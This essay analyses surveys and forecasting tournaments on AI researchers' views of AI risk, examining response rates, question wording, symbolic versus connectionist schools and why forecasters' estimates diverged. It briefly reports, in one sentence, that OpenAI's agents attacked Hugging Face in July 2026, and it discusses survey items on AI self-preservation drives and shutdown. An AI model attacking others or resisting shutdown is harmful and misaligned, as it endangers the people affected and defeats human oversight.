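A fair comparison of response rates needs the same definition for both surveys. AI Impacts reported a 15% response rate for 2023, which counts everyone who entered any response, and 14% reached the last question. The nearest UCL figures are 7.6% and 5.3%, so AI Impacts' rates were two to three times as high, helped by its $50 payments. AI Impacts also objected that the UCL team reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. The 2026 UCL paper still reports none, though it acknowledges that some self-selection is likely. Another objection, that the choice of population wasn't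 transparent, mostly no longer applies. It was about the survey's first report, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), and the later paper lists the categories and dates.

With so few replies, the 3% could be too high or too low. But for existential risk to reach 11% among everyone invited, the figure for malicious use, the people left out would have to name it more than three times as often as those included, which seems unlikely.

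### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, written for the public, UCL team member Karanam answers that the survey "suggests not". The survey's result is compatible with AI Impacts' 2023 median of 5% for extinction, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about deepfakes, which are already here. In principle, all 4,260 respondents could have given extinction a 5% chance without any of them naming it as their greatest worry.

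The UCL survey's results depended heavily on the form of the question. When respondents ticked possible harms on a list, 77% chose misinformation and fake news, as Tech Brew (2025) reported. When they had to write down one worry, 8.8% of answers mentioned misinformation. Because the open question asked for only one worry, its 3.4% figure for existential risk doesn't measure how many researchers are concerned about that risk.

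Taken literally, a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and someone who believed that figure would hardly put hype first, as 5.1% of UCL's answers did. Researchers may worry most about what is close or what they can influence, or they may not really mean 5%. The two surveys had different samples, so they can't show which explanation is right, but a survey that asked the same people both questions could.

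The surveys' questions test different claims about agreement:

| Claim about researchers | Question that tests it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They think extinction is a real possibility | What probability do you give it? | Median 5% (AI Impacts, 2023) |
| They have the same greatest worry | What one thing worries you most? | Malicious use 10.6%, existential risk 3.4% (O’Donovan and colleagues) |
| They recognise the same harms | Which of these harms could AI cause? | Misinformation 77%, data used without consent 65%, cybercrime 59% (Tech Brew) |
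| They think AI does more good than harm | Which are greater, the benefits or the risks? | Benefits 54%, equal 33%, risks 9% (Tech Brew) |

The open question makes agreement between individuals look very rare. The chance that two randomly chosen respondents share a worry is less than 7%, calculated by squaring the share of each of the 51 codes and adding the results. The chance that both ticked misinformation on the list is 0.77 × 0.77, or 59%. To compare schools using the open question, an analyst would have to compare each school's mix of worries instead of pairs of people.

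O'Donovan and colleagues compared how often some other groups mentioned particular concerns. Women mentioned bias twice as often as men (8% against 4%), and researchers in firms mentioned hype more often than others (7% against 4%). People who think AGI is inevitable were more likely to mention existential risk or alignment. Small differences like these call for caution, because testing all 51 codes against the five characteristics the team examined would take 255 comparisons, and about 13 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The team tested selectively, but the paper doesn't give the number of tests.

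### A poll about dates

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, when they expected superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41%. None of the respondents expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. The poll didn't ask about danger, but it led to a dispute that year.

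Etzioni concluded in MIT Technology Review that few of the people who should know consider AI a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied there in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that Etzioni had called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that anyone who answered "more than 25 years" in the poll saw no threat. Russell had given that answer himself and was worried. By Etzioni's reasoning, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that the headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, since 75% had not answered "never".

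Dafoe and Russell were right that the poll couldn't support Etzioni's conclusion, but their own evidence was weaker than they made it sound. They cited Müller and Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Müller and Bostrom did ask about harm, but only 29 of the 100 replied, and "bad" need not mean catastrophic. Dafoe was also a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed. FHI noted that a longer analysis by Dafoe and Russell found Etzioni's results similar to Müller and Bostrom's.

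In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said all three of them agreed that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data. He didn't defend inferring "no threat" from "more than 25 years".

In *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, Grace (2017) sorted 74 machine-learning researchers' explanations of the misunderstandings behind worries about AI. The top three categories seemed to her to express the same view, that current systems handle only narrow, well-specified problems and are extremely far from general intelligence. She also had a weak impression that AI researchers often think nobody should worry about something decades before it is likely, and so assume that worried people must expect it soon. If she is right, two researchers can agree on when something is likely and disagree only about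 how early to start worrying.

The AAAI poll could also have helped compare the schools. The society has elected fellows since 1990, when symbolic AI was still strong, so the fellows probably included a larger share of symbolic researchers than UCL's sample did. But the published totals don't separate the fellows by school.

### High risks and high benefits together

Asking whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits can make people with very different views look alike. Someone who expects huge benefits and huge risks may call them equal, as may someone who expects little of either. Bao (2022), in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, avoided this problem by asking about risks and benefits separately. She surveyed US-based AI scientists in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT, and 2,352 answered, a response rate of 8%. They rated the likelihood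 of various outcomes on a seven-point scale, and Bao used eight of these ratings, four of benefits and four of risks, to look for groups who answered alike. The benefits concerned the economy, national security, health and fighting terrorism. The risks were inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberties and job losses.

In 2025 Bao published an article on the survey with Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 40.9% of the scientists fell into its largest group, the ambivalent, who saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of scientists were positive and 9.5% were sceptical. Bao's earlier analysis of the same survey also put 41% in the ambivalent group but counted 21% as sceptics, so the share of sceptics depends heavily on how the analyst forms the groups. None of the eight ratings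 concerned extinction, so an ambivalent scientist might consider that risk serious or absurd.

Bao also found that values, such as political ideology and deference to scientists, explained 4.6% of the variation in how much risk scientists perceived, and attention to news explained another 3.5%. Research field and the breadth of a scientist's collaborations added only 0.7%, though that figure counts only variation the other factors had left unexplained. More liberal scientists and those who followed political news closely saw more risk.

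The fields Bao compared were whole disciplines, such as computer science and the life sciences, rather than schools within AI. Her data might still allow a rough comparison of schools, because respondents ticked the subfields they worked in. About 380 people (16.2%) ticked knowledge representation and about 220 (9.3%) ticked automated reasoning, both traditionally symbolic subjects. Many of them must also have ticked machine learning, though, as 80.7% of the whole sample did.

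A 2025 Pew Research Center comparison by McClain, Kennedy and colleagues found a wider gap between experts and the public. Among the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them, compared with 24% and 43% of US adults. Similarly, 73% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public. An expert could give both optimistic answers and still worry that AI will harm other people or eliminate jobs.

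The experts Pew Research Center surveyed weren't all AI researchers. Pew drew them from authors and presenters at 21 conferences, including ones on business, policy and ethics, and kept only those living in the United States. It didn't weight the 1,013 responses, so the results represent only the views of the people who answered.

Experts and the public differ much less about which harms to expect. The researchers in UCL's survey and a UK public sample had the same top three concerns: misinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. In Bao's survey, scientists rated the danger of AI giving some people too much power at 5.2 out of 7, and an earlier public sample rated it at 5.1. But scientists rated the benefit of strengthening the economy at 5.2, while the public rated it at 3.7. AI researchers therefore seem to differ from the public more about AI's benefits than about its harms,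 at least for everyday harms.

### Whether those closest to AI are less certain

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain. They draw on sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of the "certainty trough". People who produce the knowledge behind a technology know its weak points and are fairly uncertain about it. People one stage removed, such as managers or users who rely on it, are more confident. People further away, who have no stake in it or distrust it, are also uncertain. The confident group forms the trough on a graph of uncertainty against distance.

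Testing this idea requires a measure of uncertainty and at least two groups at known distances, one of them in the middle. The UCL paper mostly compares AI researchers with the general public, which leaves out the middle. It cites the wide range of researchers' worries as evidence of uncertainty, but ten researchers could each be certain of a different danger. The probability questions that O'Donovan and colleagues criticise for masking uncertainty record it better in this respect, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance has at least said how unsure they are.

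The few direct signs of uncertainty show more of it among the public than among experts. Asked what companies may use to train AI, 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. In Pew's survey, a third of the public were unsure whether AI would help or harm them, compared with at most 9% of the experts. These results don't support MacKenzie's idea, but they don't refute it either, because he expects uncertainty both among people closest to the research and among those furthest from it.

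The UCL data might allow a better test. Three-quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI, and another 20%, about 850 people, said it somewhat did. This second group may be one stage removed from the technology. The paper doesn't compare the two groups' answers, but it does compare firms with universities. Researchers in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Since firms build the most advanced systems, this is hard to reconcile with greater doubt among those closest to the technology, unless commercial interest explains it.

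If the certainty trough held in AI, it would affect how the rival schools judge each other's systems. A symbolic researcher who knows neural networks only from outside is one stage removed from them, and so might be too confident that they are dangerous or that they are safe. A connectionist judging a symbolic system would be in the same position.

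## Whether technical beliefs predict views of risk

No published survey seems to have compared symbolic and connectionist AI researchers' views of risk. A brief search of arXiv turns up only two works that come close. Field asked 111 experts about technical matters as well as risk, and Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, classified the arguments of people who aren't worried. A longer search might find a survey that compares the schools, although Grace and colleagues list about ten earlier surveys without mentioning one.

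Researchers have instead measured things related to people's technical school, some only loosely, such as where they publish, how long they have worked in the field, whether they expect AGI and whether they think today's methods can produce it.

### Where people publish and how long they have worked

Grace and colleagues reported that NeurIPS and ICML authors, who made up 58% of their 2023 sample, gave similar answers to the full sample, but the appendix behind this compares only dates. For 38 milestones, from folding laundry to HLMI, it gives the difference between the two groups' estimates of when each would have a 50% chance of being feasible. The difference was three months for HLMI and less than seven months for 35 of the 38. For the full automation of labour it was about six years, which is small for something that respondents put 93 years away. The paper doesn't break down the answers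 about extinction or other bad outcomes by venue, so it doesn't show whether machine-learning specialists and other AI researchers agree about risk.

Even comparing risk answers by venue would reveal little about the schools. In 2023 the team added the general conferences AAAI and IJCAI, but also the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), which specialise in machine learning just as NeurIPS and ICML do. Also, 529 people had published at one of the added venues as well as at NeurIPS or ICML.

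This mixing can hide a large disagreement. Suppose that symbolic researchers put the risk of extinction at 2% on average and connectionists put it at 12%. Suppose also that symbolic researchers make up 3% of the NeurIPS and ICML authors and 15% of the other authors, and that the rest are connectionists. The NeurIPS and ICML authors would then average 11.7% and the others 10.5%, a gap of about one percentage point, even though the schools differ by ten.

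The same survey might allow a better test, because respondents also named the area of AI they had worked in longest. Grace and colleagues note that some areas are methods, such as reinforcement learning, and others are outcomes, such as speech recognition. Only the methods are much use for identifying a researcher's school. If the public data file still contains these answers, anyone could compare people who named, say, automated reasoning with people who named deep learning. The symbolic group would probably be small. If there were 80 symbolic researchers and 1,000 connectionists, and about 38% of each group gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, the 90% confidence interval for the difference would extend about nine points either way. That is precise enough to detect a deep split between the schools, but not to show that they agree to within five points.

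Career length is another rough clue to a researcher's technical school, because people who entered the field before deep learning became dominant are more likely to have trained in a different one. Among all respondents, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. The share was 54.4% among those with five or more years in their current field, 51.4% among those with ten or more, and 48.0% among those with twenty or more.

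Such a decline would make sense if the older schools worried less, but people may also become harder to alarm with age. The veterans also include connectionists who kept working when conferences refused their papers. The gap is smaller when Grace and colleagues group people by when they started their doctorates, with 54.7% of those who began by 2003 giving at least 5%. They conclude that seniority had little effect. They don't report group sizes, and if only 60 people had twenty years' experience, a ten-point gap could easily be chance.

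### People who think AGI is inevitable

The 2024 UCL survey links a belief about technology to a worry more directly. O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents whether AGI is inevitable, and 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. When respondents wrote down their greatest worry, 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable mentioned existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. The 5% and 1% probably apply to existential risk and alignment separately, since each came up in 3% to 4% of all answers.

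A share of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053, and a share of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, or 0.010. Believers in AGI therefore had roughly five times the odds of naming this worry. This ratio is imprecise because the published percentages are rounded. If the true shares were 4.5% and 1.5%, it would be about 3, and if they were 5.5% and 0.5%, it would be nearly 12.

The ratio also depends on very few people. If believers and disbelievers answered the open question at the usual rate, there were about 1,900 believers and 900 disbelievers, so 1% of the disbelievers is only about nine people. The groups still very likely differ, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

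Despite the ratio of 5, 95% of the researchers who believed in AGI named something other than existential risk as their greatest worry. The believers were also more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. They may include some people who fear AGI and others who are eager for it, or people who feel both.

Disbelievers were more likely to name hype as a worry (about 10%, compared with 2% of believers, again an odds ratio of about 5). This makes sense, because someone who thinks AGI may never come will naturally object to companies that promise it. Believers named privacy more often (5% against 2%), which is harder to explain. Some other difference between the groups, such as their jobs or countries, may account for part of the pattern.

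Belief in AGI is a poor proxy for a researcher's technical school. The UCL team didn't define AGI or ask how anyone would build it. Marcus, who favours hybrid systems, also expects superintelligence eventually, so the team might well have grouped him with Hinton.

### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Field asked about the technology in more detail, in a survey that probably took place in 2024. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI for them as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

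Field identified two outlooks from these ratings. In "AI as a controllable tool", people who believe catastrophic risks are overstated also expect future AIs to be "tools without their own goals or drives" and believe humans can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. In the opposite outlook, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people expect sufficiently advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

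These clusters of statements don't prove that researchers fall into two camps, though. The same answers would still go together if researchers' opinions were spread evenly from complete confidence in human control to none. Some of the links are also nearly true by definition, since someone who is sure that people can always switch off a dangerous AI has already decided that it isn't very dangerous.

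The most useful result for comparing schools is that "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI" isn't among the five statements with the strongest correlations, shown in Field's diagram. Only 27% agreed with that statement. Confidence in today's methods therefore seems less closely related to views of risk than beliefs about goals and control are. Similarly, Hinton and LeCun, the best-known connectionists, built their careers on the same technique but disagree about whether machines will have drives that bring them into conflict with people.

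At first sight, Field's averages by profession do link confidence in current methods with worry:

| Average rating (1 to 5) | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

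The safety researchers had the most confidence in current methods and were by far the most worried about risk. But they made up only 9.3% of the sample, or about ten people, and most came from one fellowship. Academics and people in industry gave current methods almost the same rating, so comparing the two groups doesn't really test whether confidence in those methods predicts worry about risk.

Grace and colleagues could examine the link between agency and risk in a much larger group, because in 2023 they asked about 650 people how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median respondent gave only one trait, "take actions to attain power", less than an even chance. The researchers don't report in their paper whether people who thought this trait likely also gave higher probabilities of extinction.

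In Field's survey, 78% of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the body of the paper gives 77%), and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. These shares add up to about 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a danger can deserve professional attention even if the public exaggerates it. But a member of either school could agree that researchers should be concerned even if they thought catastrophe unlikely.

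### Whether unfamiliarity explains unconcern

Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the safety literature. The main example from that literature is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. A machine built to prove theorems would prove fewer if somebody switched it off, so it has a reason to avoid that, even if nobody gave it a goal of surviving.

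Only 21% of respondents said they knew this concept well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" it, which is too low.) People who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means that one answer predicts about 5% (0.23 squared) of the variation in the other. The contrast was sharper for scalable oversight, meaning ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Only 15% of people familiar with it agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

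These correlations don't show that ignorance causes unconcern. People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it than people who consider the subject science fiction. Those who join a safety fellowship, for example, learn the field's vocabulary there, but they probably applied because they were concerned. A third factor could also produce both the knowledge and the worry.

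The safety researchers might account for most of the correlation. They rated the claim that risks are overstated about 1.7 points lower than everyone else. Suppose they also scored two points higher on familiarity with instrumental convergence, and the standard deviation of the familiarity scores was 1.3. The correlation would then be about −0.19 even if familiarity were unrelated to that rating among the other hundred people. Field could check this by repeating the calculation without the safety researchers.

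In the sample, 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" reasonably well, but 51% expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge. At least 30% therefore expected something close to what the theory predicts without knowing the term well.

Field ran an experiment that could separate cause from correlation. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages to read, then asked them to rate the statements again. Three were warnings: Russell on AI that pursues the wrong objective, the computer scientist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, on the near future of AI. The fourth was a *Wired* article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, people who read the warnings should have become noticeably more worried.

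Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little for Field to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, about 22 for each passage, and reading for under five minutes is very different from knowing a literature. Still, the experiment was the only part of the survey that could have shown that exposure causes concern, and it didn't clearly do so.

Yampolskiy similarly argues that most AI researchers specialise in a branch such as knowledge representation or neural networks, which doesn't make them experts on safety. An expert on cement, he writes, isn't necessarily an expert on where to put the emergency exits. The comparison is reasonable, but it also applies to worried researchers. It would discount Hinton's fears as well as LeCun's lack of them, since both men are known for improving neural networks. Yampolskiy also wrote as an advocate. He compares denial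 of AI risk with denial of climate change, and Field cites him as putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%.

### Doubting today's methods and worrying anyway

The available surveys suggest that many researchers who doubt current methods are still concerned about AI risk. Yampolskiy lists "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI" among the reasons people give for not worrying, but this reason does not seem to be decisive for most researchers.

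The strongest evidence of doubt comes from the AAAI, the scientific society whose fellows Etzioni polled in 2016. It surveyed its wider community for AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research. A panel of 24 researchers led the work between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) dates the report to March 2025. Of the 475 survey respondents, about two-thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth of all respondents were students.

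Of these respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues also report that 77% prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly. If the same people answered both questions, at least 53% must have held both majority views, because the two shares add up to 153%.

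The same arithmetic works for Field's survey and for the 2022 survey of language researchers by Michael and colleagues:

| Survey | When people answered | View of current methods | View of risk | Smallest possible share with that view of risk but without confidence in current methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | 17% say scaling can solve practically any important language problem | 36% find an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible this century | 19% |
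| Field | Probably 2024 | 27% say existing paradigms can produce AGI | 77% say technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 50% |
| AAAI | Between summer 2024 and spring 2025 | 76% doubt that scaling will produce AGI | 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits before pursuing AGI | 53% |

The last column is approximate because some people skipped questions, and for Field's survey it counts neutral answers as a lack of confidence. It shows that researchers can be concerned about AI without believing in current methods. But the concern is mild in two of the three cases. Hardly anyone would oppose an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and a researcher could choose that answer in the AAAI survey while thinking only of biased hiring software.

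The language researchers' question was much harder to agree with, and more than half of those who found a catastrophe plausible must have rejected the claim about scaling. Their totals still don't show whether believers in scaling worried more than the rest. The share of the others who found a catastrophe plausible could be anywhere from 23%, if all of the 17% who believed in scaling did too, to 43%, if none of them did. Michael and colleagues would have to compare each person's two answers to find the actual share.

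Russell's views show that a researcher can doubt the value of scaling and still worry about AI's risks. He contributed to the AAAI report, and TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing* quotes him as saying that the vast investments in scaling "always seemed to me to be misplaced", because no comparable effort went into understanding what was going on. That lack of understanding is also a reason for concern, since people will find it hard to control a system they don't understand.

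One of Field's respondents didn't think neural techniques could ever produce AGI, but warned that people can certainly deploy AI where it is inappropriate, for example by letting a neural network control a vehicle directly. A symbolic researcher could easily hold that view. Here, doubt about the technology leads to worry about a harm other than extinction, which a survey limited to extinction would record as unconcern.

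Researchers may misjudge what others in their field think about technical questions. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, respondents overestimated their peers' faith in scaling and underestimated support for linguistic structure and for inductive bias, meaning built-in assumptions that steer what a system learns. Researchers could be just as wrong about how much the rival school worries about AI.

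The same respondents split almost evenly on whether language models understand language, one of the main points on which Marcus and Hinton differ. Hinton fears these systems partly because he thinks they understand, so comparing those answers with the answers about catastrophe would be a fairly good test of whether his reasoning is common.

These views of current methods may be out of date. The language researchers answered before ChatGPT existed, and the AAAI survey came more than a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The meaning of "current approaches" has also shifted, because developers now improve models by training them to reason in steps and use tools, as well as by making them larger. People can disagree about whether that still counts as scaling, so we can't tell from recent progress alone how the 76% would divide today.

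Yampolskiy quotes a 2009 AAAI panel that was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. Deep learning didn't yet dominate the field, so the panel's scepticism can't have been a reaction against its success.

### What the doubts are about

"Current methods" covers several separate disputes. In 2019 and early 2020, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute interviewed 25 experts about whether deep learning could lead to high-level machine intelligence, here meaning a system that performs like an average adult on tests of the abilities needed for economically relevant work. The optimists tended to stress scale and the pessimists the need for further insights. Between them, the experts named 40 limitations of deep learning. The interviewer traced much of their disagreement to five open questions:

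- **Abstraction:** can a network form general concepts from particular examples?
- **Generalisation:** can it apply what it has learned to situations unlike its training data?
- **Explanatory models:** can it learn how things work, as well as what tends to go with what?
- **Emergence of planning:** will an ability to plan appear in a network that nobody designed to plan?
- **Intervention:** can it learn about causes by acting on the world?

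The interviews covered what machines will be able to do and didn't measure how worried the experts were. They also took place before current language models existed, so experts might answer several questions differently now. But the questions are much more precise than the labels "symbolic" and "connectionist", and some should matter more for risk than others.

Planning is probably the most important of these abilities. If it can emerge from training unintentionally, people may not know what a system is working towards. Field's respondents disagreed about something close to this when they rated AI as a tool or an agent. Poor generalisation would more likely cause the kind of accident Marcus warns about, in which a system that worked well in tests fails in an unfamiliar situation. Two researchers who both doubt deep learning could therefore fear different things, depending on which of its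 abilities they doubt.

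## Forecasting tournaments and structured disagreements

In forecasting tournaments and adversarial collaborations (studies in which people who disagree work together to find out why), participants give reasons for their forecasts, read the reasons of people who disagree and may then revise their figures. Some designs also require them to name events that would change their minds. In the surveys, a researcher who gave extinction a 2% chance did not learn why a colleague gave it 30%, and neither was asked what would make them reconsider.

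In an ordinary forecasting tournament, people compete to give the most accurate probabilities for events whose outcomes will soon be known. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe a very large one on geopolitics in *Forecasting Tournaments*. People with a strong record in such contests are known as superforecasters. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) pointed out that the format suits existential risk badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Forecasters also can't be rewarded after the event for correctly predicting human extinction.

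### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is one of the researchers, tried to get round this with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, biology or other relevant subjects. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes its four stages:

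1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed them with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, who argued and revised again.
4. Each merged team saw the forecasts and discussions of other teams and could revise a last time.

There were 59 questions, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on them. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For questions about later years, they also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts and rewarded those who did it well, a technique called reciprocal scoring. The organisers also paid for persuasive arguments.

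The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. AI Impacts' surveys also counted permanent disempowerment, so their medians cover more outcomes than the experts' 3%.

The 3% is the median forecast of 29 people whom the organisers counted as AI experts because of their publications and work history, and it doesn't represent the connectionist school either. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was fairly worried about AI, wrote that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only a small part of the tournament. About 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among the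 experts and 19% among the superforecasters.

### Why so few people moved

Few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. After four months of discussion, the median forecasts for extinction caused by AI still differed by a factor of eight. In May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the Institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to revise their forecasts, and they mostly didn't.

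Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and did so more freely the longer it would be before anyone could prove them wrong. Participants who were strongly convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

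Participants also suggested that the tournament's format limited the effect of the discussion. It took place in comment threads among a dozen or so mostly anonymous participants, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly by asking people to concentrate on at least 15 questions each. He would have preferred to argue about a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability. The tournament therefore shows that this amount of discussion in this format changed little, but it does not show that argument cannot resolve the disagreement.

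McCluskey's one clear success was on a technical point. Another participant found it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand causes. McCluskey referred him to the work of Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematics of cause and effect, and the man came to think the problem might be solvable. Whether machines can learn about causes is also one of the disputes about deep learning that divide the schools, so an argument of this kind did change someone's view slightly, although McCluskey suspected the man had other, similar doubts.

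Overall, though, technical expectations explain little of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. The two groups barely differed in their forecasts of how AI would score on three standard tests in 2030. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median forecast for the probability of extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%. That is still a third of the AI experts' forecast, which was made without that assumption.

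Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Clancy's figures show a similar gap in biology, where the median expert put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100 at 10.25% and the median superforecaster put it at 4%. Beliefs about neural networks can't explain different estimates for pathogens, so part of the apparent dispute about AI seems to be a difference in how dangerous people think the world is. A comparison of schools should include a few questions on other risks to detect this difference.

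Experts and superforecasters also disagreed more about probabilities than about what to do. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to allocate an additional $10,000 for reducing existential risks.

By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions, on AI and other subjects, could be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were equally accurate overall, that both clearly beat educated members of the public, and that both underestimated progress in AI. For example, the superforecasters expected the most expensive training run up to 2024 to cost $35 million, but a leak later put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million. This record gives no reason to prefer one group's estimate of extinction risk to the other's, though it does count against anyone in either group who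 was reassured mainly by expecting AI to improve slowly.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller, more intensive project on AI alone. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks they read background material, discussed the topic online and joined video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The Institute published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

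| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Severe harm from AI over the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The sceptics' arguments contributed little to this change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after GPT-4.

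Misunderstanding doesn't explain the deadlock very well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But the organisers had chosen people because they disagreed strongly, and such people are probably harder to persuade than a typical AI researcher. The concerned group's figures were six to eight times the 3% that AI experts had given in the tournament, so groups described as "domain experts" can give very different estimates.

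### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions, usually with an answer by 2030, that would change their estimates the most. For each one, a participant gave the probability of the event, the risk of catastrophe if it happened and the risk if it didn't. The three answers have to fit together:

risk now = P(event) × risk if it happens + P(no event) × risk if it does not

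The Institute gives an example of a fairly informative question for a concerned person who puts the risk at 25%. The question is about an event she thinks has a 20% chance of happening. She would lower her risk estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. The probability-weighted average, 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, is 25, her original estimate. She expects to learn something, but she can't expect the answer to lower her estimate on average, because then her estimate should already be lower.

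This limits what any crux can do for two people who disagree. Here is an invented case in which it helps:

| | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 80% | 20% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| Risk if the event happens | 28% | 3% | 25 points |
| Risk if it does not | 13% | 0.5% | 12.5 points |

An onlooker who trusts both equally would give the event a 50% chance and expect the gap to shrink from 24 points to about 19. It shrinks only because the two disagree about how likely the event is. If they gave it the same probability, each one's expected future estimate would equal their current one, so the expected gap would stay at 24 points (unless some result would reverse which of them had the higher estimate).

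In the earlier tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators. If both sides expect similar developments by 2030, what happens by then will do little to show which side is right about 2100.

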